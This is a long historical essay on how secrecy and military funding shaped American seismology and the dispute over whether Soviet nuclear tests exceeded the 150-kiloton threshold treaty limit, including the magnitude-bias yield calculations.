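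Restrictions on cleared people can extend to facts that are already public. The Federation of American Scientists describes Energy Department training on how to respond when somebody mentions a classified fact in conversation. One recommended reply is "I never really thought about it." According to the Department of Energy list, the department did not declassify information about yields that people outside the US government had inferred from seismic measurements until 1998. Before then, a cleared scientist who discussed an outsider's published estimate may have been taking a risk.

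An uncleared academic could publish whatever she found and repeat it at an open hearing without these worries, but she could check it only against the open records.

Suppose AFTAC estimated a Soviet test at 200 kilotons, above the treaty limit, and an uncleared seismologist calculated 140. She couldn't find out whether the difference came from better records, different values of A and B, or a different bias correction. A cleared adviser might know that AFTAC's correction was too small, or that its extra stations did show a larger explosion, but he couldn't give her the secret evidence for either. Because the people who could settle the question weren't free to explain their answer, a senator without technical training would have to decide whom to trust.

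According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), a subgroup reviewing the 1996 treaty for the Academy held a two-day meeting in August 2000. There it heard from people in different positions, including AFTAC, arms control intelligence staff, the Geological Survey and Sykes.

### Jack Evernden

Evernden worked on the secret side and later criticized it. He trained in seismology at Berkeley, as Romney had, and worked on detection for the Defense Department from 1965 to 1969, first at AFTAC and later at ARPA. In the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Jack F. Evernden* (1998), he said that only a few seismologists had really been trying to solve the detection problem and that some people had tried to prevent a solution.

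Charles Archambeau worked on a different floor of the same building in Alexandria, Virginia. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Charles Archambeau* (1998), he described Evernden as a friend with brilliant ideas and an explosive temper, who tended to rush his papers, which made them easy for others to dismiss. Archambeau agreed that many colleagues did not much care about solving the problem, but he did not think there was an organised plot. He said that Romney first supported Evernden in the hope that he had the answers, but that the two later fell out over technical questions and, more seriously, over politics.

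Jack Ruina, who ran ARPA in the early 1960s, rated Evernden even higher. Barth, the historian who interviewed all of them, recalled Ruina saying that Evernden had done more for detection than all of Vela Uniform. Archambeau thought this was silly, since Evernden had built on Vela's results.

Evernden stayed in government after he left the Defense Department. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *To Promote Negotiations for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1973) lists him as chief seismologist of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and by 1987 he was at the Geological Survey. Both agencies were outside the department he was criticising, and he used his freedom to speak. In *Politics, technology, and the test ban* (1985), he argued that seismologists had solved every technical problem of verifying a complete ban and that politicians were using verification as an excuse.

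His past made him more credible to some readers, because he had seen AFTAC from the inside. It also made his confidence harder to assess, since readers couldn't tell how much of it came from secret records. His 1987 article with Gerald Marsh, a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, partly avoided this problem by using published yields for Nevada tests.

### Archambeau, Romney and the review panel

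Archambeau kept his clearance after he returned to university work. For four or five years he was one of six scientists on a panel that reviewed AFTAC's work. He told Barth that he had written a report criticising the panel and the way AFTAC and the CIA had handled the alleged Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit. AFTAC then dismissed him. He put the date somewhere between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s.

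The report went into the classified part of a congressional hearing record, and Archambeau had to collect every copy. In 1998 it was still secret despite several attempts to get it declassified, and he was not sure he was allowed to name the other panel members. He said AFTAC had always got the answers it wanted from the panel, except from him, and that Evernden and Sykes were his only allies in the argument.

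Outsiders can't properly check this story while the report stays secret. A dismissal soon after a critical report looks like punishment, but an agency may also replace an adviser whose term has ended or who works badly with the others. Archambeau gave the only account of the dismissal on record, and he was plainly still angry about it.

One known decision of the panel partly supports Archambeau. According to van der Vink and Paine, its members agreed unanimously in 1977 that AFTAC's estimates of Soviet yields were too high and needed correcting for magnitude bias, but they recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. Leaving the estimates higher than the evidence warranted is the kind of deference that Archambeau complained about. Van der Vink and Paine thank Archambeau for discussions, however, so their account may not be entirely independent of his.

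Archambeau blamed Romney in particular. He thought Romney was clever and good at sorting through evidence, but cynical about whether anyone could solve the detection problem. He also accused Romney of misusing science for political ends that Romney considered important.

Romney had been in the field longer than either of his critics. In 1949 he joined Beers and Heroy, an Air Force contractor that was developing ways to detect Soviet nuclear explosions. The American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Carl Romney* (1998) describes his central part in the Geneva meeting of 1958 and in technical talks over the next two years. He then helped to develop Vela Uniform's detection systems. Romney's *Detecting the Bomb* explains the science of detecting tests and reliably distinguishing them from earthquakes. It uses details of the early scientific studies to explain why Moscow insisted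 that others could monitor its underground tests without stations on its territory, and why Washington disagreed. In his account, seismology was central to the diplomatic argument, and officials were not using technical doubts as an excuse.

Romney's memoir covers the late 1950s to the mid-1960s, and his interview with Barth concentrates on the 1950s and 1960s. Neither is about the years when Archambeau sat on the panel, so they don't settle what happened there. Secrecy may have put Romney at a disadvantage too. If AFTAC's records gave him good reasons for caution, he could not cite those records in public to answer his critics.

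### Testimony behind closed doors

Archambeau said that most scientists could not know what Romney told Congress, because his testimony was classified. They therefore could not correct any mistakes in it or learn from what was correct. Members of Congress who heard it might form a strong opinion about a test ban but be unable to explain their reasons to the public.

Secrecy also affected open hearings. On 1 May 1973 Senator Edward Kennedy urged a Senate subcommittee to support his resolution for a complete test ban. He said that the United States had tested underground at least 249 times and the Soviet Union at least 77 times, but that the exact numbers were classified.

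The hearing still put useful evidence on the public record. The subcommittee printed an American review of progress in seismic detection, along with Evernden's written answers to questions from its chairman, Edmund Muskie. Defense Department officials and critics from outside the government testified. Readers could compare their arguments only where the evidence was unclassified.

In June 1988 a House subcommittee discussed the Office of Technology Assessment's study of seismic verification. Reagan administration officials said, without giving technical evidence, that the study was flawed and that nobody should use it to challenge the government's negotiating policy. An outsider can't tell whether such a charge rests on secret evidence, but Congress can ask for that evidence. The Foreign Affairs Committee asked the administration to supply evidence for the record, and van der Vink and Paine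 report that it again produced none. Van der Vink worked for a university seismology consortium and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, so neither was a neutral observer. But the committee's chairman agreed with them, and in a foreword to the published hearing he called the officials' charges "unsupportable and unsubstantiated".

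## Did military money change what seismologists studied or said?

Charles Archambeau's complaint about AFTAC's review panel concerned a handful of cleared advisers. Far more seismologists held Defense Department contracts, which might have led them to choose one subject over another, reach conclusions the sponsor would welcome, or keep their opinions private. The money clearly changed the size and equipment of American seismology. There is much less evidence that it changed anyone's findings, and the evidence that it kept people quiet comes mainly from Archambeau.

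### What they studied

In *The Politics of Seismology* (2003), Kai-Henrik Barth argued that nuclear testing and the test-ban negotiations had transformed seismology from a small academic field into a large one with close ties to national security. Vela Uniform paid for much of the change. Archambeau similarly told Barth that Vela had made the field grow enormously and had provided seed money for work on earthquake prediction, oil exploration and the storage of nuclear waste. He also credited Vela with tomography, which maps the Earth's interior by comparing the travel times of many waves. In 1965, while working for the company that ran Vela's data centre, he wrote what he considered the first paper on tomography with body waves.

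The field's growth did not necessarily change what seismologists studied. When Barth asked whether the Cold War had militarised seismology, Archambeau thought the field might be a counterexample. He said most seismologists in the 1960s took the money and did basic science, and it was hard to find a subject that had no bearing on test detection. AFTAC needed to know how earthquakes produce waves and how fast the waves travel through rock, and seismologists wanted to know both anyway. Archambeau said the main new emphasis under Vela, on the sources of seismic waves, came from the scientists' own interests, not from Washington.

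Military money may have shaped what interested seismologists in the first place. Archambeau had never studied seismology before he reached Caltech in 1959, where defence contracts paid for the students' research. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981), an essay by a group of critics in Berkeley, argued that the Pentagon shaped even scientists' interests and expertise by offering them a complete career, with research funds, consulting fees and seats on advisory panels. On this view, a scientist could choose freely and still choose what the Pentagon needed. The argument is hard to test, because almost any choice a scientist made would fit it.

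In the mid-1960s, a good seismologist with a subject of no military use could get money from outside the Defense Department. Jack Oliver had run a seminar at Columbia in the early 1960s on deep earthquakes, a subject so neglected that the students could read everything on it, some 20 or 25 papers. These earthquakes occur hundreds of kilometres down, far deeper than anyone can bury a bomb, so they have little to do with a test ban. Lynn Sykes, who took the seminar, recalled in the American Institute of Physics' *Lynn Sykes* (1997) that nobody even tried to get Defense Department money for the field study in Tonga and Fiji that followed. Oliver applied to the National Science Foundation, which funded it at the first attempt. From the Tonga records, Oliver and Bryan Isacks concluded that a slab of the Earth's outer shell was sinking into the interior, an idea that became central to plate tectonics.

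Sykes's most famous result depended on military money, but the military had not chosen the subject. In 1966 he set out to test a proposal by the geophysicist Tuzo Wilson about the long fractures that cut across mid-ocean ridges and give them a zigzag shape. Most people assumed that the fractures had pulled a once-straight ridge apart. Wilson reasoned that if the sea floor was instead spreading from the ridge, the rock on either side of a fracture should be sliding in the opposite direction to the one this assumption implied.

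Seismologists can work out which way a fault slipped from whether the ground first moved up or down at stations all around the earthquake. In the 1950s, John Hodgson, in Canada, collected these readings by sending questionnaires to observatories. About a fifth of the answers were inconsistent, which was enough to misidentify the type of fault. Sykes could read the original records himself, because Lamont had film copies from ARPA's worldwide network. He spent two or three days on each earthquake, and within about three months he had analyzed a dozen, which showed that Wilson was right. ARPA had not bought the network to test continental drift, but without it Sykes might have spent years collecting the records.

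A sponsor could also shift a scientist's attention. In the late 1960s the government was preparing two large nuclear tests on Amchitka Island in the Aleutians, and the agency responsible wanted Lamont to study earthquakes there. Sykes and Oliver would not monitor the tests, but they accepted a grant for a general, unclassified study of the region. Sykes said the work got him more involved in Alaska and in earthquake prediction. In 1971 he published a forecast of where large earthquakes were likely in southern Alaska and the Aleutians. Within a year, an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 struck one of the places he had named, near Sitka.

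ARPA most clearly got its way on instruments. Harry Sonnemann, who managed the installation of the big Montana array, told the American Institute of Physics how Robert Frosch persuaded the Defense Department to spend $10 million on it despite many seismologists' doubts. Contractors installed instruments in 525 boreholes. The Pentagon once set aside $110 million for eleven such arrays, but changed its mind within days. University seismologists would probably have bought something smaller if the choice had been theirs.

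Military money may also have affected seismology through the research it didn't support. Japan offers a rough comparison, because it had a large community of seismologists before Vela built up the American one. Sykes recalled that the Japanese worked almost entirely on Japan, while Americans took a more global view. He put the difference down to Japan's frequent damaging earthquakes and a certain insularity, and he found Californians rather local too, though a programme for watching Soviet test sites would also encourage a global view. The Japanese resurveyed the ground every few years to measure its slow movements, while surveyors in California did so only every few decades until the 1960s. Such surveys help to show where strain is building up before an earthquake, but they are no use for detecting nuclear tests. This gap was much older than Vela, but a civilian programme of the same size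 might have closed it sooner.

Historians have had the same argument about other sciences. Paul Forman (1987) argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* that military money had turned American physics towards techniques and devices useful to the armed services, while physicists still believed they were in charge. Daniel Kevles (1990) replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* that to call this distortion is to assume that physics has a true course, when physics is simply what physicists do. Naomi Oreskes (2021) made a more easily checked claim about oceanography in *Science on a Mission*, that US Navy funding had led scientists to learn a great deal about some aspects of the ocean but left them ignorant of others, including marine life.

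The scientists had sought military money themselves. Oreskes's earlier chapter *An Evidentiary and Epistemic Shift* (1999) describes geophysicists who hoped, before the United States entered the Second World War, that the Navy would help them explore the sea floor, while the Navy was planning to recruit geophysicists. According to an essay in the magazine Berfrois, discussions of military funding easily turn into praise and blame, but Forman was right that its effects were pervasive and harmful.

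Like physics and oceanography, American seismology grew quickly under a dominant military patron, and its scientists were just as ready to fit their proposals to the patron's priorities. Its data were more open than oceanography's, though. The Navy classified detailed charts of the ocean floor, but anyone could buy the earthquake records that ARPA paid for. And while successful research in physics might give the armed services a better radar, in seismology it might help to end nuclear testing, which much of the Defense Department wanted to continue. Critics of Vela therefore worried less that the sponsor would get the results it had paid for than that some of its officials hoped the research would fail.

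### What they found

It isn't obvious which conclusion the Defense Department would have preferred, because its own people disagreed. The American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with John M. DeNoyer* (1998) describes a Berkeley-trained seismologist who studied discrimination at the Institute for Defense Analyses and then managed Vela for ARPA. DeNoyer favoured a test-ban agreement with the Soviet Union. He also pushed for an experiment on decoupling, one of the main technical arguments that opponents of a ban were using. In December 1966 the United States fired a small nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi. The cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, which was far less than Albert Latter had predicted but enough for the argument to continue.

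Several seismologists who had received defence money later published conclusions that the government disliked. Jack Evernden had worked for AFTAC and ARPA. Sykes and Evernden (1982) argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that seismic networks could monitor a total ban, even if a country took extreme measures to hide small explosions. Evernden and Marsh (1987) wrote in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* that the claims that Moscow had broken the 150-kiloton limit were incorrect. Archambeau, whose graduate studies Vela had funded, agreed.

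The Pentagon's own experiments also produced inconvenient results. According to van der Vink and Paine, when it fired the LONGSHOT nuclear test in the Aleutians in 1965, the formula derived from Nevada tests made the explosion look nearly four times as large as it was. This was a warning that the formula could also overstate the size of Soviet tests.

The dissent of a few outspoken people doesn't show that money had no effect on everyone else. Historians know about Evernden and Archambeau because they disagreed, whereas a contractor who shaded an estimate to suit a sponsor would have had no reason to mention it. The dissenters also had their own views. Archambeau came from a union family and already felt strongly about a test ban as a student. In *Science and National Security Policy*, an address from 1986–87, the physicist Ruth Howes warned that scientists' political opinions may bias their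 results, sometimes through honest mistakes, and her warning applies to supporters of a ban as much as to opponents.

Nationality may have mattered too. In a 1998 *Physics Today* article, Barth noted that Soviet and American scientists in the late 1950s had disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and how to interpret data. Vela had barely begun, so its contracts can't explain that split.

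Contracts might also have rewarded seismologists for leaving the problem unsolved, since an unsolved problem brings in more money. Archambeau came close to saying this when he said that the government did not want to fail, but many scientists did not want to succeed, each for his own reasons. He said Frank Press and Oliver considered the obstacle political and used the money to educate students. But he also insisted that the problem was hard, partly because the same records can fit more than one model of the Earth. We can't tell from his account whether slow progress was due to the difficulty of the problem or a lack of effort.

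In Archambeau's closest example of direct interference, he said that Carl Romney and others at AFTAC had discouraged him from working on an issue he was sure he could solve. Romney told him it wouldn't work. Archambeau called this a lie because he believed Romney had never looked into it. Barth's notes do not name the issue, so nobody can check who was right. Managers often advise against ideas they think are bad, and AFTAC was not the main source of money for university research. Archambeau himself said AFTAC had little effect on the science and was slow to use the results.

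Officials could change a finding after the scientist had reported it. In Howes's account of how the Reagan administration made national security policy, a junior official who might not know the subject wrote a paper without references. Agencies then fought over it and shortened it until the president received a page or two with a box to tick. She said that officials might suppress results for political reasons during this process, and that secret technical work had no peer review, so readers took excellent and shoddy studies equally seriously. Van der Vink and Paine similarly blamed opponents of a test ban for misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring.

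Paul Richards, another seismologist with long support from ARPA and the Air Force, has made the same complaint. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2026) announced that his February talk there would cover what happens when policy makers are hostile to a conclusion that technical experts strongly hold.

### What they would say in public

In the 1980s, Archambeau was responsible for the seismic research in a project that the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) ran with Soviet scientists to monitor nuclear tests from inside the Soviet Union. Some of his former friends thought he had lost his mind, and he sometimes argued against a former student. He believed these critics were mainly worried about their contracts. He said scientists who seemed disloyal to the national interest could lose their funding, especially in the Reagan years, when officials such as Richard Perle,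 an assistant secretary of defense, were hostile to work with the Soviets. Many seismologists were frightened and stayed away.

This is one man's explanation of other people's motives. In the notes, Barth names nobody who lost a contract for speaking out or for working with the Soviets. Some of the critics may honestly have thought the project naive. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* reported that the government was sceptical of the project but did not openly oppose it. Congress was soon paying for university stations in the Soviet Union.

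Still, the field was so small that applicants usually knew who was judging them, and a rumour about one lost contract might have been enough to spread fear.

According to Archambeau, James Brune disliked working on the contracts because he thought the government was misusing the research and did not really want to solve the detection problem, which made the whole effort a charade. Archambeau saw some truth in this but did not believe there was a conspiracy or a plan to misuse the science. Brune's objection does not seem to have ruined his career. The Los Angeles Times called him internationally prominent when he was chosen to help lead the American team in the Soviet Union.

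Sykes complained more about control of information than about money. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, he said that very conservative people, particularly at DARPA, had tried to contain the subject. When he joined the American negotiating team in 1974, two people controlled almost all the information on how to estimate the yields of Soviet tests from seismic measurements, and both seemed determined to prevent a complete test ban. He mentioned no threat to his grants, and he later took part in at least five congressional hearings. Archambeau said that some people accused him, Sykes and Evernden of working against American security.

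Government employees faced a stricter rule than university contractors. Howes wrote that anyone in the executive branch had to follow White House policy when speaking publicly, and that academic scientists found this hard to get used to. Under that rule, Evernden, who was at the Geological Survey in 1987, should not have told *Physics Today* readers that the charges of Soviet cheating were wrong. His agency may not have enforced the rule, or he may not have cared.

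Archambeau said that most of his colleagues at Caltech also leaned towards a test ban, though less strongly than he did. Press held much the same opinion but was far more passive about it. In 1978, as President Carter's science adviser, Press issued a report urging the Pentagon to expand its research programme, partly to create a pool of scientists who knew its needs. Scientists who privately favoured a ban may have stayed silent in public because of their contracts, because they preferred research to politics, or because they hoped to have influence from inside the government.

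### A better test

Nearly all of this testimony comes from memory. In 1998, about thirty years after many of the events, Barth interviewed people who had taken part in the test-ban debate. Seismologists who never took defence money, or who took it and said nothing that people remembered, hardly appear. Without them, nobody can tell whether contractors spoke out less than other seismologists did.

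A historian could do better by starting with a list of everyone who published in the main American seismology journals between, say, 1960 and 1990. Contract files and the acknowledgements in papers would show who had defence money and when. Hearing transcripts, articles and petitions would show who publicly supported or opposed a test ban. The historian could then compare people of similar age, rank and speciality, since experts on explosions were more likely both to win contracts and to be invited to testify.

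ARPA's seismic budget fell sharply in the 1970s for reasons that had little to do with any one scientist's opinions. If seismologists became more outspoken after losing their contracts, that would suggest that they had held back because of the funding. A historian could also look for an effect on findings by comparing estimates of the same explosions from seismologists with and without military money. Comparing American papers with those from countries without a programme like Vela, before and after 1959, could help show whether the money affected which topics seismologists studied.

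A comparison of funded and unfunded seismologists would involve small numbers. Even if 18 of 60 funded seismologists (30 percent) had publicly supported a ban, against 10 of 20 unfunded ones (50 percent), a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

Self-censorship is also hard to measure, because people who keep quiet out of fear seldom record it. Science's *Trump’s ‘fear factor’* (2025) describes how Rebekah Tromble, a social scientist at George Washington University, started a programme to advise scientists and journalists facing harassment, but announced it quietly because she was afraid of losing its funding. Her reason became public because she told a reporter. For the seismologists of the 1960s and 1980s, the best substitute for such an admission would be private letters, which a historian could compare with what the same people said at hearings while their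 contracts were up for renewal.

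## Who was right about alleged Soviet cheating on the 150-kiloton limit?

From 1976 to 1990, seismologists with different employers and different access to secret data estimated the yields of the same Soviet explosions. Some concluded that the Soviet Union was violating the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit, and others that it was complying. In 1988 American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet test site, which gave seismologists a way to check their estimates. The measurement supported those who had concluded that the Soviet Union was complying.

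### How a legal test could look illegal

To find an explosion's body-wave magnitude, a seismologist takes the largest swing in the first few seconds of the P-wave, divides it by the length of one cycle of the wave (usually about a second), takes the logarithm and corrects for distance. Averaging the results from many stations gives mb. To convert it into a yield of *q* kilotons, the seismologist uses the relation mb = A + B log *q* and corrects for magnitude bias. The Office of Technology Assessment printed no values for A and B, because the American ones were secret, but Evernden and Marsh worked out their own from released Nevada yields. For larger explosions, their result amounts to:

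mb = 3.96 + 0.8 log *q*

By the Nevada formula, a 150-kiloton test in Nevada should have an mb of about 5.70. The same explosion at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, would produce larger P-waves. If the magnitude bias between the two sites is 0.35, its mb would be about 6.05. An analyst who put 6.05 into the Nevada formula would get about 410 kilotons and accuse Moscow of testing at nearly three times the limit.

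The analyst can avoid this by subtracting the bias first, but has to know how large it is. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government chose a bias of 0.2 in 1977 without saying why. Sykes later used 0.35, and Evernden and Marsh preferred 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. The table applies their formula to a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons.

| Correction applied | Estimate if the true bias is 0.35 | Estimate if the true bias is 0.45 |
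|---|---|---|
| None | 410 kilotons | 550 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 230 kilotons | 310 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 150 kilotons | 200 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 110 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

An error of only 0.1 in the correction changes the yield estimate by about a third. Too large a correction is also dangerous because it could make a 200-kiloton test look legal. According to van der Vink and Paine, AFTAC's review panel had this risk in mind when it recommended a low correction in 1977, but a low correction meant that tests near the limit would look like violations.

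The bias comes from the rock far below the test sites. Nevada lies in a tectonically active region, and the rock beneath it is unusually hot and may be partly molten. Hot rock absorbs much of a P-wave's energy. The rock under Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, and lets more of the energy through.

Seismologists could estimate the bias without knowing any Soviet yields, because surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh used a formula for surface-wave magnitude (Ms) that they said applied to explosions in hard rock anywhere:

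log *q* = 0.762 Ms − 1

The Nevada body-wave formula had given 300 kilotons for the LONGSHOT test in the Aleutians, whose actual yield was 80. LONGSHOT had a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of 3.9, for which the surface-wave formula gives about 94 kilotons, a much closer estimate. This isn't a fully independent check, since LONGSHOT may have been one of the explosions used to derive the surface-wave formula.

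Yield estimates based on surface waves can also be wrong. An explosion shatters the surrounding rock and can release stress already stored in it, which adds waves like those of a small earthquake. Seismologists can recognise this problem from Love waves, surface waves that shake the ground sideways and that a simple explosion hardly produces. They can then correct the estimate or leave the test out.

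Other evidence also pointed to a large bias. P-waves travel more slowly through hot rock. Those running along the base of the crust moved at about 7.9 kilometres a second under Nevada, compared with 8.2 to 8.3 under the Soviet sites. The Soviet Union had published arrival times of P-waves at Semipalatinsk for decades. Evernden used the relation between delay and energy loss to calculate a bias of 0.45 for the site.

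### Why nobody had calibrated the Soviet site

Seismology had little to do with the choice of 150 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow in 1974. Henry Kissinger raised the figure after learning that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits.

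The Nixon and Ford administrations knew that estimates of Soviet yields were accurate only to within about a factor of two. They accepted this uncertainty because a long series of illegal tests would show up anyway, and one or two that escaped notice would bring little military advantage.

The treaty's protocol included a remedy for the bias. After ratification, each country was to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area. Seismologists could then have calibrated a formula for the Soviet site itself by comparing these yields with the magnitudes they had recorded. But President Carter wanted a complete ban and withdrew the treaty from the Senate, so the exchange did not take place. In the 1980s some senators hesitated to approve the treaty because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, even though ratification would have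 provided data to improve the measurements. The exchange might not have satisfied everyone, since the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

Both countries said they would observe the limit from March 1976. AFTAC soon reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. From 1981 the Reagan administration made the accusation publicly, in reports that described "likely" violations.

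Evernden and John Filson had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s while working for the Defense Department, which cleared their study for open publication. The department had therefore funded and staffed the research that undermined its later accusations. The government did not accept that a correction was necessary until 1977.

### The case that Moscow was cheating

The best-known accuser was Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who also opposed scientific work with the Soviets. Lewis's *Seismology, Schmeizology* (2007) reports that Perle told a television interviewer there was "significant evidence" of Soviet tests above the limit. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, treated Soviet violations as a fact.

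In 1983 Ralph Alewine and Thomas Bache gave the charge a scientific basis, arguing in the American Geophysical Union's *Eos* that seismic signals showed a Soviet test of more than 150 kilotons. By 1988 Alewine was director of DARPA's nuclear monitoring office, and Bache managed geophysics work at Science Applications International Corporation, a defence contractor. Lewis, an arms control scholar who plainly despises Perle's position, says the debate was mainly about the equation for converting magnitude into yield at the Soviet site.

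The Office of Technology Assessment describes two arguments for suspecting cheating. The first, that several Soviet tests had much larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, depends almost entirely on the bias correction.

The second argument for cheating was that the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk grew over time. Their magnitudes were about 5.8 for about two years after the limit took effect, then rose to about 6.2, roughly a threefold increase in yield. If the Soviets had been testing at the limit at first, the later explosions must have been far above it. This argument is harder to dismiss, because a fixed bias cancels out in comparisons between tests at the same site.

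But this argument depends on a guess about Soviet plans. Evernden and Sykes suggested in a letter to *Science* in 1984 that Moscow might have moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, to Kazakhstan. Evernden and Marsh's formula and bias give about 55 kilotons for a magnitude of 5.8 and about 173 kilotons for 6.2. By these figures, the early tests were well below the limit and the later ones were close to it.

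### The case that Moscow was complying

Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes, both at Columbia, used surface waves to respond to Alewine and Bache. In *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984), they measured the magnitudes of the larger Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982. They calculated yields from surface waves alone for explosions at the Kazakhstan site that had released little or no stress from the surrounding rock. They then used those yields to work out the relation between body-wave magnitude and yield for the site, applied it to the other tests there, and confirmed a large bias.

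The University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection* reports that Sykes and Cifuentes put the seven largest Soviet tests of those years close to 150 kilotons, whereas people who alleged cheating had claimed between 260 and 800. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula without any correction gets yields roughly in the upper part of that range.

Sykes was not neutral. Columbia University says he worked for more than 50 years to halt nuclear testing. As one of the treaty's negotiators, he had also seen secret material that most academics had not. But he and Cifuentes published their method in a scientific journal, where Alewine, Bache or anyone else could check it for mistakes.

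Evernden and Marsh, who both worked at government institutions, calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions that Sykes and Cifuentes had measured, once from body waves and once from surface waves. Without correction, the body-wave estimates were three to four times as large as the surface-wave estimates. Correcting for a bias of 0.2 still left a clear gap. The two sets of estimates agreed when the correction was 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

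Even with a bias of 0.45, five large tests came out between about 155 and 195 kilotons, averaging 175. A bias of about 0.5 would have removed the excess. Evernden and Marsh expected the explanation to be some detail of the rock or a small error in their formula, but admitted that nobody had shown this. Their figures made yields of several hundred kilotons very unlikely, but did not rule out that a Soviet test had exceeded 150 kilotons. The two governments had agreed, however, that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations of the treaty.

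As a different check, Sykes used the warheads that the Soviet Union had deployed. Between 1973 and 1976 it introduced missiles whose warheads had yields between 300 and 600 kilotons, according to CIA estimates that did not come from seismology. With a bias of 0.2, the Soviets appeared to have tested very little in that range but to have fired five explosions of 600 to 800 kilotons, for which they had no known warhead. With a bias of 0.35, the estimates for those five fell to 400 to 500 kilotons, about the right size for the new warheads. The argument assumes that Soviet engineers tested the warheads at full yield, and it depends on secret CIA estimates that reached the public through a journalist.

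Evernden and Marsh tried to compare the two countries' entire test programmes. A modern thermonuclear weapon has a small nuclear explosive, the primary, which sets off a larger second stage. Evernden and Marsh inferred from officials' public remarks that primaries yield at most 10 to 20 kilotons and that designers need to test them often. They estimated American yields from the announced depths of the explosions, since the United States followed a fairly regular rule of burying larger devices deeper.

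With no bias correction, the Soviet programme of the mid-1960s appeared to have no tests between 10 and 14 kilotons and a peak at 80 to 112, which would have been a strange way to develop primaries. As Evernden and Marsh raised the correction towards 0.45, the Soviet pattern came to resemble the American one. This is weaker evidence than the surface waves, because it assumes that Soviet designers worked much as Americans did. The correction also changed the estimated total yield of all Soviet underground tests, which was 59 megatons with no correction and 19 with the corrections that Evernden and Marsh preferred.

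Sykes's *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (*Scientific American*, January 1987) argued that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields and that keeping to the treaty had held back Soviet warhead development. If he was right, the false accusations also hid a benefit of the treaty.

### Disagreement inside the government

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had good reason to want testing to continue. Yet its internal studies found no evidence that the Soviets had cheated, according to a letter from Michael May that Marsh quoted in 1983. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, repeated this conclusion to Congress in 1985. Milo Nordyke, who led its work on verification, testified in February 1987 that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit. Livermore had classified data and its interests favoured the accusers, so its conclusion is harder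 to attribute to politics than Sykes's.

A Defense Intelligence Agency review panel found that seismic evidence was the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields, but administration officials also cited other evidence. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a House committee that "the totality of evidence" strengthened the finding of likely violations. Other intelligence might have helped his case, but it would have had to be very good to outweigh the seismic records.

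According to the Office of Technology Assessment, panels of seismologists that the government supported kept recommending a larger bias correction, and officials raised it several times in about a decade. Paul Richards told a House subcommittee in May 1986 that the official position had recently changed. The new value was secret, and censors removed some of his words before the testimony became public. Officials still alleged likely violations in 1987 and 1988, after at least some of these changes.

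When the committee asked Burns for his reasoning, he said that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and "that is why we say that it is likely" that the Soviets were violating the treaty. Inaccurate measurements are a reason for doubt, but they don't make cheating more probable than compliance.

Robert Barker, who led the American delegation in talks on limiting tests, also gave a one-sided description of the uncertainty. He told Senate committees in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have an actual yield as high as 300, "with 95 percent probability". The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. The chance of three such tests in a row all doing so was about one in 64,000. Yet Barker's listeners could easily have thought that a 300-kiloton test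 would probably pass as legal.

The last figure applies only to random errors, which differ from one test to the next. Too large a correction would have made every Soviet test look smaller than it was, which Moscow could have exploited. The evidence showed that the official correction had been too small, so the government was more likely to see violations that had not happened than to miss real ones.

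### A panel with both sides on it

Three congressional committees, two of which oversaw intelligence, asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study the problem. The office had officials and their critics work through the evidence together, which was more useful than comparing their testimony would have been.

Its 19-member advisory panel included university seismologists, staff from all three nuclear weapons laboratories, defence contractors, a former director of the CIA and the former head of the agency's arms control intelligence staff. Sykes and Bache were members, and they also attended the office's workshop on yields with Alewine, Archambeau and AFTAC's Robert Zavadil. AFTAC and DARPA supplied material for the published graphs, and the Energy Department's classification office helped with the study.

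The office could draw on people who knew the secret methods and still publish conclusions that readers could partly check. It printed yield estimates by Sykes and his colleagues for the six largest explosions at the Kazakhstan site from 1976 to 1986, instead of the secret values of A and B. The estimates, calculated from unclassified records using a bias of 0.35, ranged from 140 to 161 kilotons and averaged about 150.

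These yields are lower than Evernden and Marsh's formula would give. With a bias of 0.35, it puts a magnitude of 6.2 at about 230 kilotons. Sykes's group must have used somewhat different magnitudes or constants, so agreeing on the bias would not have settled every yield estimate. Both groups still concluded that the tests gave no good evidence of cheating.

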